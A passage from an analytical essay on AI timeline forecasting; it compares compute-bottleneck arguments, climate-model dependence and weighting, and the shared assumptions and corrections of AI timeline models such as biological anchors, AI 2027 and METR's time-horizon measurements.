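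### The compute bottleneck

The most common objection to the feedback model is that researchers need computing power for experiments, and better software does not produce more chips. In the mild version, extra researchers always help, but less than they would if compute grew with them. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, doubling the workforce multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. With r at 1.5, each software doubling needs 59% more effort than the last, so each takes 26% longer than the one before. The accelerating column in the table then becomes the column for r = 0.75.

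Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three when compute is fixed. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.96 becomes 0.32.

In the severe version, extra researchers eventually stop helping. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) examines it with a standard economic formula. With equal weights on labour L and compute K, research effort is

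(0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. If both inputs start at 1 and ρ is −0.2, effort can never exceed 2^5, or 32, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs could make research only about 30 times faster. If ρ were −1, they could only double its speed.

Growth cannot keep accelerating under any such ceiling, even if λ/β is far above 1. The threshold result therefore fails for these models, although it held under every change in the previous versions. Whether labour can replace compute is a detail that matters, like the shape of the grid in the lattice gas.

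One reply is that the ceiling may be high enough not to matter much. At 30 times the present speed, a year of progress would take about 12 days. Another reply is that the ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude, so a strict bottleneck should have shown up by now. This reply is weaker if progress is limited by experiments near the size of the largest training runs, because their cost rises as those runs grow.

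The choice between these two inputs can reverse the conclusion, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) found in the first empirical estimate of how well labour substitutes for compute at leading AI companies. In its baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute would not necessarily stop the feedback. If progress requires frontier-scale experiments, compute may remain a bottleneck even after AI systems do all the cognitive work. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed because small experiments can mislead researchers about large systems, but some extrapolations from very small scales already work.

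Even if many modellers derive the same threshold, their agreement supports only the conditional claim that automated research will accelerate if r is above 1 and no bottleneck slows it. Researchers have to observe AI research itself to find out whether r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve the software. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The large runs would need about as much compute as training a leading model, which few organizations can afford. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, because better estimates of r depend on those figures.

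## What climate science learned about counting models

Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates of r share a method, so they count as fewer than three independent estimates, but nobody has measured how many fewer. Climate scientists have tried to measure this for their own models. They have dozens of models of the same climate and decades of observations to compare them with.

Most of these models take part in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which the World Climate Research Programme started in 1995. Modelling groups around the world run the same experiments, such as simulating a given rise in greenhouse gases, and pool their results. Climate scientists call the collection an "ensemble of opportunity" because nobody designs it and any institution with the resources and interest can contribute. *What does it mean when climate models agree?* (Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton, 2010)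 found 118 articles in six leading climate journals that relied on agreement between models for confidence in a result, and urged the field to check how independent the models were.

### How climate models come to resemble each other

A full climate model has components for the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice. Building one from scratch is a huge job, so groups reuse existing work. According to *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019), groups share published research, formulas for small-scale processes such as clouds, sections of code, and the observations they use to judge a model. Sharing observations matters even for groups that write all their own code, because they may adjust their models to match the same temperature record.

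Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, drew a family tree of climate models from their output alone. They compared how temperature or rainfall varied across the globe and over time in each model, and grouped the models that behaved most alike. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did models with versions of the same atmosphere component and successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) added the next generation in a sequel. The new models matched observations better and the worst of the old ones were gone, but most of the new models were strongly tied to their predecessors. So when the two generations agree, many of the newer models are partly agreeing with their own earlier versions.

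Kuma and colleagues (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, reconstructed the code ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and found 12 main families. Models in the same family often have similar climates. In a supplement to a 2022 draft, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson counted the configurations each family had contributed. The largest increase they give is for the CCM family, from 3 in CMIP's third phase to 17 in the fifth and 32 in the sixth. In an unweighted average, a family gains influence with every configuration it adds, even if that configuration contains no new idea.

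### How many models there effectively are

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, made what they believed was the first explicit estimate of an effective number of models. They used 24 models from CMIP's third phase and 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and wind, averaged over 1979–1999. Their method has three steps.

1. At each point on the map, subtract the observed value from the simulated one and divide by the observed standard deviation. This gives every model an error map for every quantity.
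2. Average the 24 maps to find the error that the models have in common, and remove from each map the part that matches it.
3. Correlate the remaining maps with each other and convert the correlations into an effective number.

The error that the models shared was large. For winter rainfall, the correlation between a model's error map and the average error map ranged from 0.52 for the least typical model to 0.81 for the most typical.

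One way to do the third step uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations, which show how much of the variation follows each distinct pattern:

effective number = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

If every pair of n models has the same correlation r, this simplifies to n / (1 + (n − 1)r²), which is the earlier formula for averaged forecasts with r² in place of ρ. For the 24 climate models, the effective number was about 7.5, which is what this formula gives when r is 0.31. A different method gave about 9. A 25th model would have added 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with 4.2% if the models had been independent.

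Near-copies explain surprisingly little of this overlap. Nine pairs of models had clearly similar errors, and both models in each pair came from the same institution or shared code. Yet when Pennell and Reichler dropped six of these models, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Most of the overlap must come from similarities across the whole group.

The figures of 7.5 and 9 are also too high for judging how far the models' average could be from the truth, because they leave out the common error, which averaging cannot reduce. With that error included, the eigenvalue method gives only 3 to 4. Even this may be too high, because the method squares the correlations. With 24 models and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, it gives 3.6, whereas the earlier formula for the variance of an average gives 1.9. The eigenvalue method counts the distinct patterns of error in a group, and a group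 can have several even if its average is not much more accurate than one or two independent models.

The effective number of models also depends on the quantity. It was near 3 for some smooth quantities, such as temperatures high in the atmosphere, and near 15 for some patchy ones. All of these estimates concern the average present-day climate, which may reveal little about how well models simulate trends.

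Even good models can have correlated errors. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that models should agree where observations have settled how a process works, so independence is desirable only where they have not. Chance also produces correlation. Suppose two perfect models simulate one particular year. Neither can predict that year's weather, and we calculate both errors by subtracting the same observation. If the real climate varies as much from year to year as each model does, the errors will have a correlation of 0.5 even though the models are independent. Averaging over two decades, as Pennell and Reichler did, reduces this problem.

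### Weighting for skill and independence

Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, in *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble*, warn that duplicated code can bias both the average and the spread of a group of models, and make the sample look larger than it is. One remedy is to give less weight to models that have close relatives in the group and more weight to models that match observations. In a scheme that Knutti and others published in 2017, model i gets a weight proportional to

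e^(−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²)).

Here Dᵢ is the distance between model i's output and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The scientist chooses σ_D and σ_S, the scales for judging whether each distance is large. The numerator is larger for models whose output is closer to observations. The denominator is 1 for a model with no similar models and rises by up to 1 for each near-copy.

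Suppose two identical models project 4.5 °C of warming, a third, very different model projects 3 °C, and all three match observations equally well. A simple average is 4 °C. The scheme divides each copy's weight by 2, so the copies get 25% of the total weight each, the third model gets 50%, and the average falls to 3.75 °C. If the copies matched observations well enough to double the numerator of their weights, all three models would again have equal weight.

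Abramowitz and colleagues cite work by their co-author Nadja Herger in which groups of models chosen for skill alone sometimes had a less accurate average than groups chosen at random. The best choice of models also changed with the variable, region, period and set of observations.

Climate scientists need to test a weighting scheme on data that they did not use to set the weights. Observations of the future don't exist yet, so they use a model-as-truth test. They remove one model from the group and treat its simulated past as the observed record. They then weight the other models by how well they match that past, and check whether the weights improve the group's forecast of the removed model's future. In Herger's tests, choosing models by their past average temperature improved forecasts of this century, but choosing them by their past temperature trend improved only the match to the past.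 A model-as-truth test cannot detect an error that all the models share, because the model used as the truth has the same error.

For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend a simpler method they call institutional democracy, which includes one model from each institution. They make exceptions for copies that appear under two institutions' names and for models from the same institution that differ substantially.

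*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that weighting models by their skill and independence has shown promise for specific uses, but that climate scientists have not agreed on how to use present observations to narrow projections more broadly. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a proposal to stop combining the models into one projection and to choose policies knowing that any of several credible models may be correct.

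### Parker's doubts and Lloyd's defence

When all the models predict the same thing, scientists still have to decide how much to believe it, however the models are weighted. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, considers whether agreement makes a prediction likely to be true, significantly increases confidence in it, or makes a claim to have evidence for it more secure. Parker finds that none of the arguments examined shows any of these for interesting predictions from current climate models. To infer that an agreed prediction is probably true, for instance, a scientist needs reason to think that at least one of the models is likely to be right about it, much as the investigator in Room A needed a real witness. An ensemble of opportunity doesn't provide that reason, because nobody chose its members to cover the plausible ways the climate might behave.

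Dethier describes this as the apparent consensus in the literature, at least for hypotheses about the future, but attributes the problem to relying on agreement rather than to the models themselves. The same models could be more informative if used in other ways.

Lloyd (2014), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, defends climate scientists' confidence by adding evidence from outside the models. The main example is 20th-century warming. Fourteen models, in 58 simulations that included greenhouse gases, gave an average rise close to the observed 0.8 °C. Five models, in 19 simulations with only natural causes such as volcanoes, also agreed with one another, but on too little warming. Measured temperatures were therefore needed to show which group was right.

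Lloyd then adds evidence for the mechanism. In the 19th century, John Tyndall's laboratory experiments established that carbon dioxide and other gases can warm the air. Greenhouse gases also produce a different pattern of warming than a brighter sun would, both across the map and at different heights, and observations match the greenhouse pattern. Finally, there is some evidence for each of the rival cloud formulas, though they contradict each other. Agreement among the models contributes one step to this argument by showing that the greenhouse mechanism gives the observed warming under several reasonable treatments of clouds.

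This argument is stronger than one based on agreement alone, but it does not refute Parker, because Lloyd's conclusion is about what caused past warming, while Parker's concerns predictions. A good match to past warming is also limited evidence about future warming. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that models with higher climate sensitivity tended to assume a weaker overall push from human activity, largely because they assumed more cooling from air pollution. These differences offset each other in simulations of the 20th century but may not do so for the 21st.

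### The models that ran too hot

CMIP is now in its seventh phase. In the sixth, the latest that modellers have completed, several models had a much higher climate sensitivity (the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) than other evidence supported. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, put the likely range at 2.5 to 4 °C. It based this range on several lines of evidence, including the physics of individual processes, the warming so far and ancient climates.

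The IPCC then used observations to adjust the models' projections of warming instead of reporting their raw average. Figures in *GCMagicc v1* (2026) show how much this changed the median projections for the end of the century.

| Emissions | Raw models | IPCC assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.3 °C | 1.8 °C |
| Intermediate | 3.1 °C | 2.7 °C |
| High | 4.3 °C | 3.6 °C |

With high emissions, the middle of the raw model projections is close to the top of the IPCC's range of 2.8 to 4.6 °C. Shared code seems to be part of the reason. Kuma and colleagues found that weighting models by ancestry partly reconciles the sensitivities of the fifth and sixth phases, which suggests that some of the increase came from changes in how many models each family contributed. But reweighting did not remove the whole difference, so the IPCC still needed the outside evidence.

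Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, object that the IPCC's exclusion of extreme models by expert judgement is hard to validate. They instead weighted 37 models by how well each matched observed temperatures. Their average estimate of the warming caused by each tonne of carbon dioxide was higher than the IPCC's, with less uncertainty. The method did well on data held back for testing, but the analysis covers only 2016 to 2024, a short period for a climate that varies naturally from year to year. Weights based on fit alone also don't correct for similarities between related models, and the 37 include both CESM2 and a variant of it, CESM2-WACCM.

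### What carries over to AI forecasts

The simplest habits from climate science are easy to apply to AI timeline models. A reader can trace where each model got its equations and data, and count several versions of the same model as one. This will probably remove only part of the dependence between models, as it did for Pennell and Reichler. A reader can also let good outside evidence about a shared assumption outweigh any number of models that make it, as the IPCC did with climate sensitivity.

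Dependence is much harder to measure among timeline models. Pennell and Reichler could compare whole maps of errors for 35 quantities. A timeline model gives a date for an event that has not happened, and perhaps a few earlier predictions that can already be checked. Suppose two timeline models have each made five such predictions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.96, so the models could be nearly independent or nearly copies of each other.

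Climate modellers also have better reasons than AI forecasters do to trust what their models share. Climate models share physics that will still hold in 2100, such as the conservation of energy and the absorption of heat by carbon dioxide. The core of an AI timeline model is more often a trend, such as the growth of effective compute, which could end if investors stopped paying for it.

Short records also make skill weights less useful. In the earlier example of a milestone ten doublings away, a steady curve and an accelerating one gave dates 21 months apart. But after two doublings they are less than three weeks apart, so weights based on how well each curve fits a record that short would be almost equal.

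Forecasters could still borrow the model-as-truth test. They would treat one timeline model as the truth, generate the record it implies up to today, and check whether the other models that best fit this record also give the dates closest to the first model's. If they don't, the record is too short to choose between the models.

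## What AI timeline models have in common

Climate scientists draw family trees of their models, and it is easy to do the same for AI timeline models because there are few of them and their builders usually say what they borrowed. Most belong to one of two families. Models in the older family estimate how much effective compute a human-level AI needs, using the human brain as a guide, and project when developers will have that much. Models in the newer family extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

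### Computation and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a forecast known as "biological anchors". Its milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation training such an AI would take with the methods of 2020, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, how quickly computation would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend. In the forecast, the milestone arrives when developers can afford the training run.

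The first of these estimates was the hardest, and Cotra made it in several ways, called anchors. Some anchors estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network about as large as the human brain. That amount depends on how far ahead the AI must plan, and Cotra tried periods from seconds to years. Another anchor counts all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. The essay *Biological Anchors* gives an overall 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

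The choice of anchor affected the forecast much less than the assumed growth rate of effective compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay, reports that the dates barely change if we keep only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that must plan over hours or days. The most advanced AI of 2020 was about 12 orders of magnitude short of the requirement. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate the essay attributes to Cotra, closing the gap takes about 22 years, and a requirement ten times higher adds less than two. (Cotra's median was later than this rough calculation suggests, partly because the model had spending grow more slowly in later decades.) The essay puts actual growth at 10.7-fold a year, which would close the same gap in under 12 years.

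Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Cotra had said this component had the least research behind it. Every anchor used the same figure, so comparing the anchors could not have exposed the mistake.

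*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long it would take to go from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. The model uses Cotra's method to estimate the computation needed for full automation, and assumes that a smaller amount is enough for 20%. It also adds feedback to Cotra's framework. As effective compute grows between those two levels, AI systems take over more of the tasks in hardware and software research. The extra research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and automates more tasks. The model predicted human-level AI in about 2040 with Davidson's settings, but gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on growth in computation and algorithmic progress.

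Epoch AI released its own model, GATE, in 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it as using Cotra's method for the requirement and Davidson's approach to automation. GATE's median settings give 2034. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch AI had also programmed Davidson's model and run its simulations. Epoch AI's trend data then moved Davidson's date forward. So if GATE and the updated Davidson model both give dates in the early 2030s, the agreement is between two closely related models.

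### The length of tasks

The newer family depends on measurements from METR, a research organisation that tracks the time horizons of AI systems. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) was written for AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It uses METR's measurements to forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, defined as an AI that matches a company's best engineer on any coding task, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for each of its engineers.

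Their time-horizon method has five steps.

1. Start from 15 minutes, the length of task that a leading model of early 2025 completed 80% of the time.
2. Choose a horizon that would be enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years of work and Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
3. Let the horizon double, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling takes equally long, 45% that each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.
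4. Add about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than they release.
5. Shorten the total, because AI will increasingly speed up the research. By the time a superhuman coder exists, Lifland expected it to make progress in algorithms 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic 5.5 times.

Both forecasters' medians were in 2027.

The AI Futures Model replaced this method in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The model also extrapolates METR's time horizons, but uses them to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires. It then projects the growth of effective compute separately. That growth can slow when investment, chips or new researchers run short, and speed up as AI does more of the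 coding. In later stages AI also takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model has no separate input for data, and in effect assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

With Lifland's settings the median was late 2030, and with those of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's builders, it was 2029. Both then moved their personal forecasts later, to mid-2032 and 2030, to allow for possible errors in the model. Kokotajlo preferred a growth curve in which doublings get easier, and replacing it with steady doublings moved the date to 2034. With steady doublings of four months each, the recent pace, the date was 2030.

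### Growth and base rates

Some methods work without an estimate of how much computation is enough. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) summarizes two of them. One, from a report by David Roodman, extrapolates from the long history of world economic output and implies that growth will pass 30% a year sometime between 2043 and 2065. AI isn't part of Roodman's method, but it is one of the few things that could plausibly cause such growth.

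The other method estimates the chance of transformative AI using only how long people have tried to build it, how much they have invested and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. In the simplest version, each year of effort has the same unknown chance of success, and every value of that chance is equally likely at the start. After 65 years of failure, from 1956 to 2021, the probability of success in the next 15 years is 15/81, or about 19%. The report that Karnofsky cites also counts researchers and computation. Its central estimates are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

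### The assumptions side by side

The table leaves out the AI Futures Project's revenue and coding-uplift methods, which date from August 2026. If two entries in a column have the same detail after "yes", the models use the same source or method for that input.

| Model | Progress follows effective compute | A benchmark trend continues | A chosen level is "enough" | AI speeds up its own research | Data and hardware never halt progress |
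|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Yes | No | Yes, brain-based | No | Yes |
| Compute-centric takeoff (2023) | Yes | No | Yes, brain-based | Yes, task by task | Yes |
| GATE (2025) | Yes | No | Yes, brain-based | Yes, task by task | Yes |
| AI 2027, time horizons (April 2025) | Indirectly | Yes, time horizons | Yes, a time horizon | Yes, a rising multiplier | Yes |
| AI 2027, benchmarks and gaps (April 2025) | Indirectly | Yes, time horizons | Yes, a list of skills | Yes, a rising multiplier | Yes |
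| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Yes | Yes, time horizons | Yes, a time horizon | Yes, coding and then taste | Yes |
| Economic growth | No | No | Yes, 30% growth | No | Not considered |
| Base rates | Partly | No | No | No | Not considered |

The two families overlap more than they appear to. The AI 2027 model, as corrected by Lifland in May 2025, assumes that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress, as Davidson's model does.

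Every AI model in the table has a "yes" in the last column, although several allow the growth of computation to slow. Evidence from outside the models supports this assumption for the next few years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* examined possible bottlenecks in computation, power and data, and found that developers could probably overcome each of them until 2030. It doesn't test the assumption in the first column, though, because it starts from the premise that "Compute scaling is the key to AI progress."

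The brain and the time horizon in the third column are very different guides to what is enough, but they can lead to similar dates because effective compute has been growing so fast. At 10.7-fold a year, a thousandfold disagreement about the requirement changes the date by less than three years. If a brain-based model gives 2030 and a time-horizon model gives 2032, the closeness of those dates is little evidence that either requirement is right.

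### Several angles in 2021

Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, drew on several methods to argue that transformative AI was likely this century.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Base rates | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own view | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

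The medians from the survey and the anchors are close, and both fall within Roodman's range of 2043 to 2065. The base rates are much lower, but Karnofsky used them to judge how much evidence a forecast of transformative AI should need, rather than as a rival forecast.

These methods differ far more than Cotra's anchors do, so their agreement could in principle have been strong evidence, but each part of it is fragile. The survey matches the anchors only under one wording of the question. As Karnofsky noted, a smaller group of respondents saw a different wording and gave much later dates. A later survey, in 2023, had a median of 2047 under one definition of the milestone and 2116 under another. The anchors gave a date in the 2050s only because of the mistaken figure for algorithmic progress. With the right figure, Cotra's method would have given a much earlier date and disagreed with both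 the survey and Roodman.

Karnofsky disclosed that Open Philanthropy had produced many of the reports, and acknowledged that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. Outside experts reviewed most of the reports, but checking a report for errors does not produce a second forecast. Nobody had better data on algorithmic progress at the time.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejects the anchors altogether, in an imagined debate with Open Philanthropy. It argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computation is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computation a given level of knowledge requires. Only the first is easy to graph. The last is almost completely unknown, and brains are no guide to it because they use computation so differently from AI systems. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and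 forecast human-level AI for 2010. Supercomputers reached the required speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

On this view, Cotra's use of several anchors doesn't help. Yudkowsky wrote: "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you". He also suspected that the adjustable rate of algorithmic progress had let the model arrive at a date 30 years away, the traditional forecast for the milestone.

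Yudkowsky's general claim now looks too strong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that no new paradigm has made effective compute useless as a measure, and that Cotra's framework gives a reasonable date once the growth rates are corrected. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, since Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used this approach around 2000 to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. But Yudkowsky's narrower point about repetition was right. Varying the anchors tested only one input, and the error was in a different one, which he had called tunable.

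### Two methods in AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic had a second method, benchmarks and gaps, which Lifland trusted more. It starts with the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks with automatic scoring. It then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work, such as longer projects, larger codebases and the lack of automatic scores. Lifland's medians from the two methods were 2027 and 2028, and Jurkovic's were both 2027.

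The two methods had much in common. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the largest gap in the second method, the time horizon, using the same initial doubling time and the same probabilities for the three curves as in the first. Both methods also used the same multipliers for AI's help with research.

The RE-Bench date was the most distinctive part of the second method. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and found that AI would reach a score of 1.5, about the level of the best humans, in 2026. The curve needs a ceiling, which they put at around 2.0, and they reported that moving it by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that this range excludes ceilings such as 1.4, with which AI would never reach 1.5. The simulation used each forecaster's personal range of dates rather than the fitted curve, and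 Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

Later corrections show that the agreement between the methods established little. In May 2025 Lifland fixed several mistakes, the largest of which was that both methods had neglected diminishing returns to software research. The time-horizon method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the other method's moved from December 2028 to March 2030. Both medians moved later, by 18 and 15 months, as we would expect if the methods shared most of their error.

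The other result comes from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch, who used the second method with their own inputs and got a median of 2032. They expected the time-horizon gap to be shorter than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but most of the other gaps to be much longer. Adding up the median sizes of the gaps gives about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, though this is only a rough guide because the medians of skewed distributions don't add up exactly. So changing the method moved the date by at most 16 months, while having FutureSearch apply the second method moved it by at least three years.

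The AI Futures Model then pushed back the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by up to five years, from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's median settings. About two years of the delay came from estimating a smaller effect of AI on research before that milestone. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and updated estimates of other inputs each added about a year. Its builders say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

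### When a stable answer is a warning

titotal's best-known criticism concerns the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction s of the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − s^n) / (1 − s)

months. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds T/(1 − s). With T at 4.5 and s at 0.9, the limit is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years wherever it starts.

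One reader tested this by changing the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. This adds about 36 doublings, so reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes about 46 doublings instead of about ten. The table gives the months needed to reach it, not counting any speedup from AI helping with the research.

| Each doubling is shorter than the last by | From 15 minutes | From 15 nanoseconds |
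|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 207 |
| 5% | 36 | 81 |
| 10% | 29 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 30 |

The worse starting point delays the predicted date by 13 and a half years with steady doublings, but by only 15 months with the curve from AI 2027. In the full simulation, the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the runs use other curves, but the single most likely date was still in the middle of 2026.

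A result that stays nearly the same when the inputs change is usually considered robust, and sometimes it should be. For the lattice gas, physicists can explain why most details of the collision rule do not matter. In the AI 2027 model, however, the input that was changed should matter. An AI that can only do tasks lasting nanoseconds is surely much further from replacing an engineer than one that can work for 15 minutes. If a model gives nearly the same date for both, something else must determine the date, and here T and s do. In the last column of the table, changing s alone moves the date by almost 15 years.

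The same effect brought the two forecasters closer together. Lifland's threshold of ten years of work is 80 times Jurkovic's, a difference of more than six doublings. That puts their dates 28 months apart with steady doublings, but less than eight months apart with the accelerating curve. Someone who saw only the two dates might think the forecasters had similar views about what a superhuman coder requires.

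The forecasters replied that titotal had changed the starting horizon but wrongly kept the length of the first doubling fixed. They think the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If AI systems had a shorter horizon today, they would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer. Suppose the horizon were 3.75 minutes, two doublings below 15. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, as titotal assumed, Jurkovic's threshold arrives only three months later. If the starting point instead moves back along the curve, the two extra doublings take 5.6 and 5 months, and the threshold arrives almost 11 months later, so the starting point matters again.

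This answers the complaint about nanoseconds well, but it assumes that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, which needs separate support. The forecasters gave two reasons to expect some acceleration, though neither gives a figure of 10%. First, a system that outperforms humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doublings never reach. Second, the skills needed for very long tasks, such as planning and noticing mistakes, probably carry over from one long task to another better than specialized knowledge does. The forecasters also said that they should have given accelerating curves more than 45%.

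The figure cannot be estimated from past data either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data.

They also accepted that titotal had found a bug. In the step that models AI's help with research, the code sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 3.06 at the halfway point, instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing it made the median about nine months later. Together, the corrections prompted by outside criticism and a few of the forecasters' own moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The bug fix also made the accelerating curve match past time horizons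 much better. The forecasters called this luck because they had not checked the match before publishing.

### The record behind the time horizons

All the models in the newer family take their starting point and their trend from METR, so an error in METR's measurements would affect all of them. METR gives each AI system about 230 tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled human. It then fits a curve in which the probability of success on a task of length t is

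1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. The parameter β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

In March 2026 METR published a note on how much the results depend on choices like this. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, METR tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length. Estimates of the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates of the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

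A model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks, which flattened its fitted curve. When METR changed those failures to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR concluded that reasonable choices of analysis mostly keep the estimates inside the published confidence intervals, which often run from half to twice the estimate. This is robustness of inference, meaning that several analyses of the same data agree. The choice of tasks affects the estimates most. When METR left out the minority of tasks that are public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, largely because the model had done very well on a few RE-Bench tasks. No task is longer than 30 hours, whereas Jurkovic's threshold is about 250 hours of work and Lifland's is 20,000.

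An error that affects only recent systems distorts a forecast more than one that affects all systems equally. Suppose METR's record shows horizons growing 16-fold in 18 months, or doubling every 4.5 months, and a milestone is ten doublings away, or 45 months at that pace. If every horizon in the record is twice the true value, the pace is unchanged but the milestone is 11 doublings away, or 49.5 months. If only the latest horizon is twice the true value, the real growth was eightfold, or one doubling every six months, and the 11 doublings take 66 months. Every model that extrapolates this record would predict the milestone too early by a similar amount, so their dates would still agree.

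## How agreeing AI forecasts fared in 2025 and 2026

An error in METR's time horizons would affect every model that extrapolates them, so forecasters need methods that don't use time horizons. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, added two such methods in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used them alongside the old method to forecast when the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Model's first milestone, would arrive, and the three dates were close. In November, METR published an estimate that contradicted one part of the model, and all three methods relied on that part.

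### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

Each method uses the AI Futures Model to project the growth of effective compute. The methods differ in how they estimate how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires.

The time-horizon method requires an estimate of how long a task an AI must be able to complete. Lifland and colleagues list two weaknesses: nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters disagree about how much the growth of time horizons will accelerate. The inputs also changed a lot within a few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon (at 80% success) from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much, and had shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date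 moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement would account for about six months of that change.

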